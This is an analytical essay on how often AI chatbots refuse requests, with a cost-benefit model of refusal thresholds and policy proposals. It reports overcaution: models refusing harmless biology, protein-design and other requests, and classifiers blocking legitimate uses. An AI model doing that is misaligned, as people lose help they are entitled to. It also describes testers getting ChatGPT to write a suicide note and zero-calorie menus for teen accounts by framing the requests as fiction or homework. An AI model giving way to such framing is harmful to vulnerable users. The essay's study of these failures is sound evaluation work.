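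Anthropic's Fable and Opus models later refused cybersecurity requests less often. In *GlobeBench*, refusals fell from 80% for Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, though it chose a "wider safety margin" than it might have because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

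Other companies' records are mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals had fallen almost to zero in newer versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen but had risen in Google's Gemma 2. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found larger differences between model families than between generations of the same family, so a company's approach to training seems to matter more than the age of its model.

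### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI trained its older reasoning model, o3, to decide from the question whether to answer or refuse, which made the model sensitive to wording. o3 gave the electrical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same details and began with "Tell me how to light" the compound.

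Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. During training, one grading model scores each answer for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Suppose the novelist asks how much foxglove would kill a man. OpenAI's formula multiplies each answer's scores for helpfulness and safety, which are invented here. An exact dose might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. A description of the symptoms without the dose might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6. Training therefore favours the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

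To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to about 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%, with the rest ties. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but it was also more capable, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

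The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

The effect on false refusals is less clear than the gain in helpfulness suggests. In the controlled comparison by automatic graders, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts and only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. OpenAI's four-point scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and one that adds only safety education 2, so a refusal's score can double even though someone with a good reason for asking still doesn't get the detail she wanted. The method therefore seems to have made refusals more useful and harmful answers less dangerous, without much reducing the number of harmless requests that go partly unanswered.

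All the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the automatic graders applied OpenAI's own rules. The reviewers didn't see those rules, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that also tested chatbots on violence, reached the opposite conclusion. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and found GPT-5 more likely to give harmful responses. The two results may differ because the group counts partial answers more harshly, as it did in a later report.

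### Four accounts for 13-year-olds

In November 2026 the group, which now also calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *Safety Not Found*. The group's researchers registered four ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They tested 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and judged 41% of the answers harmful, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

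The researchers then retried the prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely, using tricks such as presenting a question as homework or fiction. This raised the share of prompts that got harmful answers to 82%. If the percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to about 49 at first, and the tricks worked on roughly another 49 of the remaining 71. The 82% therefore measures how often a persistent teenager, rather than an ordinary one, could get a harmful answer.

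Some of the answers are hard to defend. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" note to a child's parents in under a minute when the researchers called the request a fiction exercise. It refused to design menus around extreme calorie limits, then gave hypothetical examples, including one for a day with no calories. The researchers had linked each account to a parent's, but the parents received only three alerts in total, all about suicide or self-harm.

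Other answers may be less clear-cut, because the group counted an answer as a failure if it contained any information that could enable harmful behaviour, even with a warning or a crisis line. OpenAI permits general information and asks whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm, so a safe completion could fail under the group's rule. That rule is reasonable for some questions from a 13-year-old, but it makes the results hard to compare with OpenAI's.

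The Center for Countering Digital Hate also has a stake in the result, because a finding that ChatGPT was safe would have undermined both Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI and the group's own petition, *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it*. The group's earlier research is helping the lawsuit, according to its announcement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

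A second group, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found similar problems. It has a different stake, since it gets some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates. The institute put the same prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch failed to direct teenagers to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Some protections had become worse, though OpenAI disputed the findings.

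The Center for Countering Digital Harm did not report how often ChatGPT wrongly refused children, who might ask about anorexia for a biology class or about a friend who cuts herself. In its announcement, the group said that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". Taken literally, this standard would require ChatGPT to refuse almost every question about food, medicines or sadness. A less absolute standard has to weigh the harm that answers could do against their value.

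### When is a refusal worthwhile?

Let p be the chance that answering a request leads to harm that a refusal would have prevented. B is the value of the answer and H is the cost of the harm. Answering brings society a benefit of B and an average cost of p × H. Society should therefore want a refusal when p × H is greater than B, or:

p > B/H

The company has different stakes. It gains g from answering, through subscriptions and satisfied customers, and loses L if the answer leads to harm, through damages or lost reputation. It does best for itself by refusing when:

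p > g/L

The following figures are illustrative. An answer is worth $1 to society, the harm would cost $10,000, and the company gains $0.10 from answering.

| Situation | Gain from answering | Loss if harm follows | Refuse when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for society** | $1 | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Company with full liability** | $0.10 | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Company fearing the press, obscure topic** | $0.10 | $100 | 1 in 1,000 |
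| **Company fearing the press, after a scandal** | $0.10 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose a nurse asks about the signs of an overdose, and the chance of harm is 1 in 50,000. The average harm is $0.20, below the answer's $1 value, so the model should answer. A company with full liability would expect to lose $0.20 to gain $0.10, so it would refuse. It would also refuse after a scandal, when its expected loss would be $2.

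Now suppose someone asks for a detail with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm. The average harm is $5, so the model should refuse. But if no newspaper is interested in the topic, the company expects to lose only $0.05, so its model answers. Fear of the press can therefore lead the same company to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones, depending on what reporters are writing about.

Full liability is too strict here because the company pays for all the harm but receives only a tenth of the benefit. Its threshold would be right if it expected to pay a tenth of the harm, or $1,000, which could happen by accident if only one victim in ten sued and won. If only one in a hundred did, the expected loss would be $100, and the company would be as lax as it is on an obscure topic. Liability makes a company too strict only when victims have a good chance of being paid.

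Customers can correct some of this. If a refusal costs the company another $0.90 because users complain or leave, the company loses $1 in total by refusing, and full liability then leads it to the right threshold. Bad press about false refusals, like the criticism of Gemini's over-caution, has a similar effect.

A company that relies on its own risk assessment can aim directly for a threshold of 1 in 10,000, if it cares about the benefit and harm to other people. But it has to estimate p. If its estimates are ten times too high, it will refuse whenever the true chance exceeds 1 in 100,000, just like the company with full liability. If they are ten times too low, it will answer even when the true chance is as high as 1 in 1,000.

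For biology, those estimates are very uncertain. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial that tested whether models from mid-2025 helped beginners with laboratory work relevant to virology. There was no statistically significant benefit overall, but so many people failed in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a benefit, and there were signs of improvement on some steps. Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their stricter biology protections as a precaution during the same period.

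Whether a refusal prevents harm also depends on what other companies' models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the dangerous questions in *BioTIER*, so a refusal by Claude may only send someone to another model. *BioTIER* did not check whether the model's answers were accurate or usable, so a refusal by a more capable model could still prevent harm. A court would probably look first at the company whose model gave the answer, so each company has reason to refuse even when its refusal prevents little harm.

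### Where the predictions fail

The press prediction fits Meta before its scandal, when the company kept allowing romantic chats with children although safety staff had warned about the danger. It also fits Google's decision to stop generating any pictures of people. It doesn't fit xAI, which responded to a week of terrible coverage of Grok by limiting the feature to paying users. It also doesn't fit most of the incidents in *RealHarm*, after which the organisations made no visible change.

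Most press stories evidently don't multiply a company's expected loss by a thousand. Even a large scandal raises the expected loss mainly for requests that resemble the published example. That would explain why Meta deleted a few passages and left others. If Meta had used a single threshold for all requests, it would have become stricter about everything.

Copyright filters fit the liability prediction well, since Claude declines to reproduce poems that anyone may print. Legal and medical advice fits it badly, although the answers could lead to lawsuits. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often models declined prompts in 14 categories of harm. The models declined about 95% of prompts about violent crime and 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of those about specialised advice. Customers value that advice, so companies gain more by answering, and a warning can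 reduce their liability. German social networks also left up most reported posts, despite the threat of large fines.

The model's largest failure concerns suicide and eating disorders. Dozens of families had sued by November 2026, so under the model, ChatGPT should refuse teenagers too often. Instead, testers kept getting harmful answers. OpenAI may expect to pay for only a small part of the harm, since courts have not settled whether it is liable. But its written rules for teenagers were already strict, and a stricter threshold does little good if the system doesn't recognise that a request for a goodbye note is dangerous when the user calls it homework.

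The simple model assumes that the company knows the chance of harm for each request and only has to choose a threshold. In practice, the company also has to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and pressure can make it better at this as well as stricter. Google improved at this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though pressure may not have been the reason.

Risk assessment did not reliably produce the right threshold for refusals either. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions, and Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless protein-design tasks. But testing can find problems earlier than waiting for complaints. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt.

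Whether Anthropic was too strict about biology depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose that one protein-design request in 10,000 comes from someone dangerous, and that Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 make the same errors in real use as in *RefusalBench*. Grok would answer 18.3% of the dangerous requests, and Opus would refuse 73.6 percentage points more of the harmless ones than Grok would. Opus's strictness would be worthwhile only if answering a dangerous request were at least 40,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is easy to imagine if the request could lead to a pandemic. Youden's J gives the two error rates equal weight, so it can rank Grok far above Opus even where Opus would be the better choice.

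### Would publishing error rates help?

False refusals rarely harm a company, because few users notice them and nobody sues over them. Publishing each model's rates of false refusals and harmful answers would help customers and journalists see the false refusals. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that does this for biology. A similar tracker for medicine, law and self-harm could show whether a company that tightened its rules after a lawsuit had reduced harmful answers or only refused more people.

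One figure per launch wouldn't be enough, because three of the four models that Marshall and colleagues retested changed substantially within weeks. The tests should also cover the finished product, including its classifiers and fallbacks, and count partial answers separately. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models often gave hedged, incomplete help with the riskiest tasks, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Testers would need to keep some questions secret, because otherwise a company could train its model to pass.

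In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also favours transparency, along with targeted safeguards and better tools for parents, and argues against blanket bans. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. If each state defined a dangerous answer differently, companies would have reason to follow the strictest definition everywhere.

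### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all damages if it meets certain conditions. In the illustrative example, a law that limited the company's loss to $1,000 would move its threshold from 1 in 100,000 to the right level. But victims would receive less compensation, and nobody knows the real values of B, H and g well enough to choose the limit. If victims already rarely win, the same law would make a company that refuses too little refuse even less.

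The conditions of a safe harbour for chatbots matter more than its limit on liability. If it required only a low rate of harmful answers, it would give companies a reason to refuse legitimate requests, just as American copyright law gives websites a reason to remove lawful material. A better safe harbour would require companies to measure both kinds of error and fix serious failures within a set time. Companies should also be able to improve a filter without opponents using it in court as an admission, which music publishers tried to do with Anthropic's filter.

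Courts could achieve something similar through ordinary negligence law if they weighed the value of an answer as well as its danger. The company would then owe damages only for answers it should have refused. It could answer the nurse's question without fear of liability, even if one person in 50,000 misused the same answer. But a jury that has just heard about one death may find it hard to give much weight to the other 49,999 people, who aren't in court.

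### Outside audits

Independent auditors could check a company's error rates and its estimate of the danger. The existing outside tests are useful, but many of the testers have a stake. One campaigns against OpenAI, another takes money from AI companies, and a third works for a company that uses models for research. The Center for Countering Digital Harm and the Youth AI Safety Institute both found that alerts to parents often don't work, and because their stakes differ, that finding deserves more trust than either group's total score.

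An auditor with access to a company's systems could do more than these groups. It could see which layer refused a request and sample real conversations, with users' names removed. It could also have experts on both sides grade them, such as a virologist who needs answers and a biosecurity specialist who worries about them. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it, while one that a regulator appoints may worry mainly about being blamed for a disaster. Publishing the questions after each audit, except the dangerous ones, would let others check the judgements.

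### Verified access for professionals

Verifying users can lower the chance that an answer causes harm. Suppose a million people ask for the same risky detail. Each answer is worth $1, but 200 of the people would use it to cause $10,000 of harm each. Answering everyone would provide $1 million of value and cause $2 million of harm, so the model should refuse them all. Now suppose the company can verify 100,000 of the users as professionals, and only two of the dangerous people are among them. The chance of harm is 1 in 50,000 for the verified users, compared with 1 in 5,000 for the whole group. Answering the verified users would provide $100,000 of value and cause $20,000 of harm, and the company can keep refusing everyone else.

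Marshall and colleagues propose a system in which a model would answer ordinary biology questions for anyone, give information useful for both research and weapons only to verified scientists, and withhold the most dangerous details from nearly everyone. Anthropic already varies what its models will do in cybersecurity by level of access. With Opus 5, it began letting all users look for flaws in readable source code, which mostly helps defenders. It kept blocking searches for flaws in finished programs, which attackers need more often.

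Verified access could also exempt historians from OpenAI's limits on discussing past attacks, much as adults can already have its limits for teenagers lifted by proving their age. It works less well for people without an institution to vouch for them. A virologist at a small hospital in Malawi may have more trouble proving her credentials than a student at Harvard, and no professional body certifies novelists. Criminals can steal or buy verified accounts, so the company would still have to monitor how people use them. Millions of ordinary people ask questions such as whether two medicines are safe together, and requiring credentials for those questions would turn most of them away.
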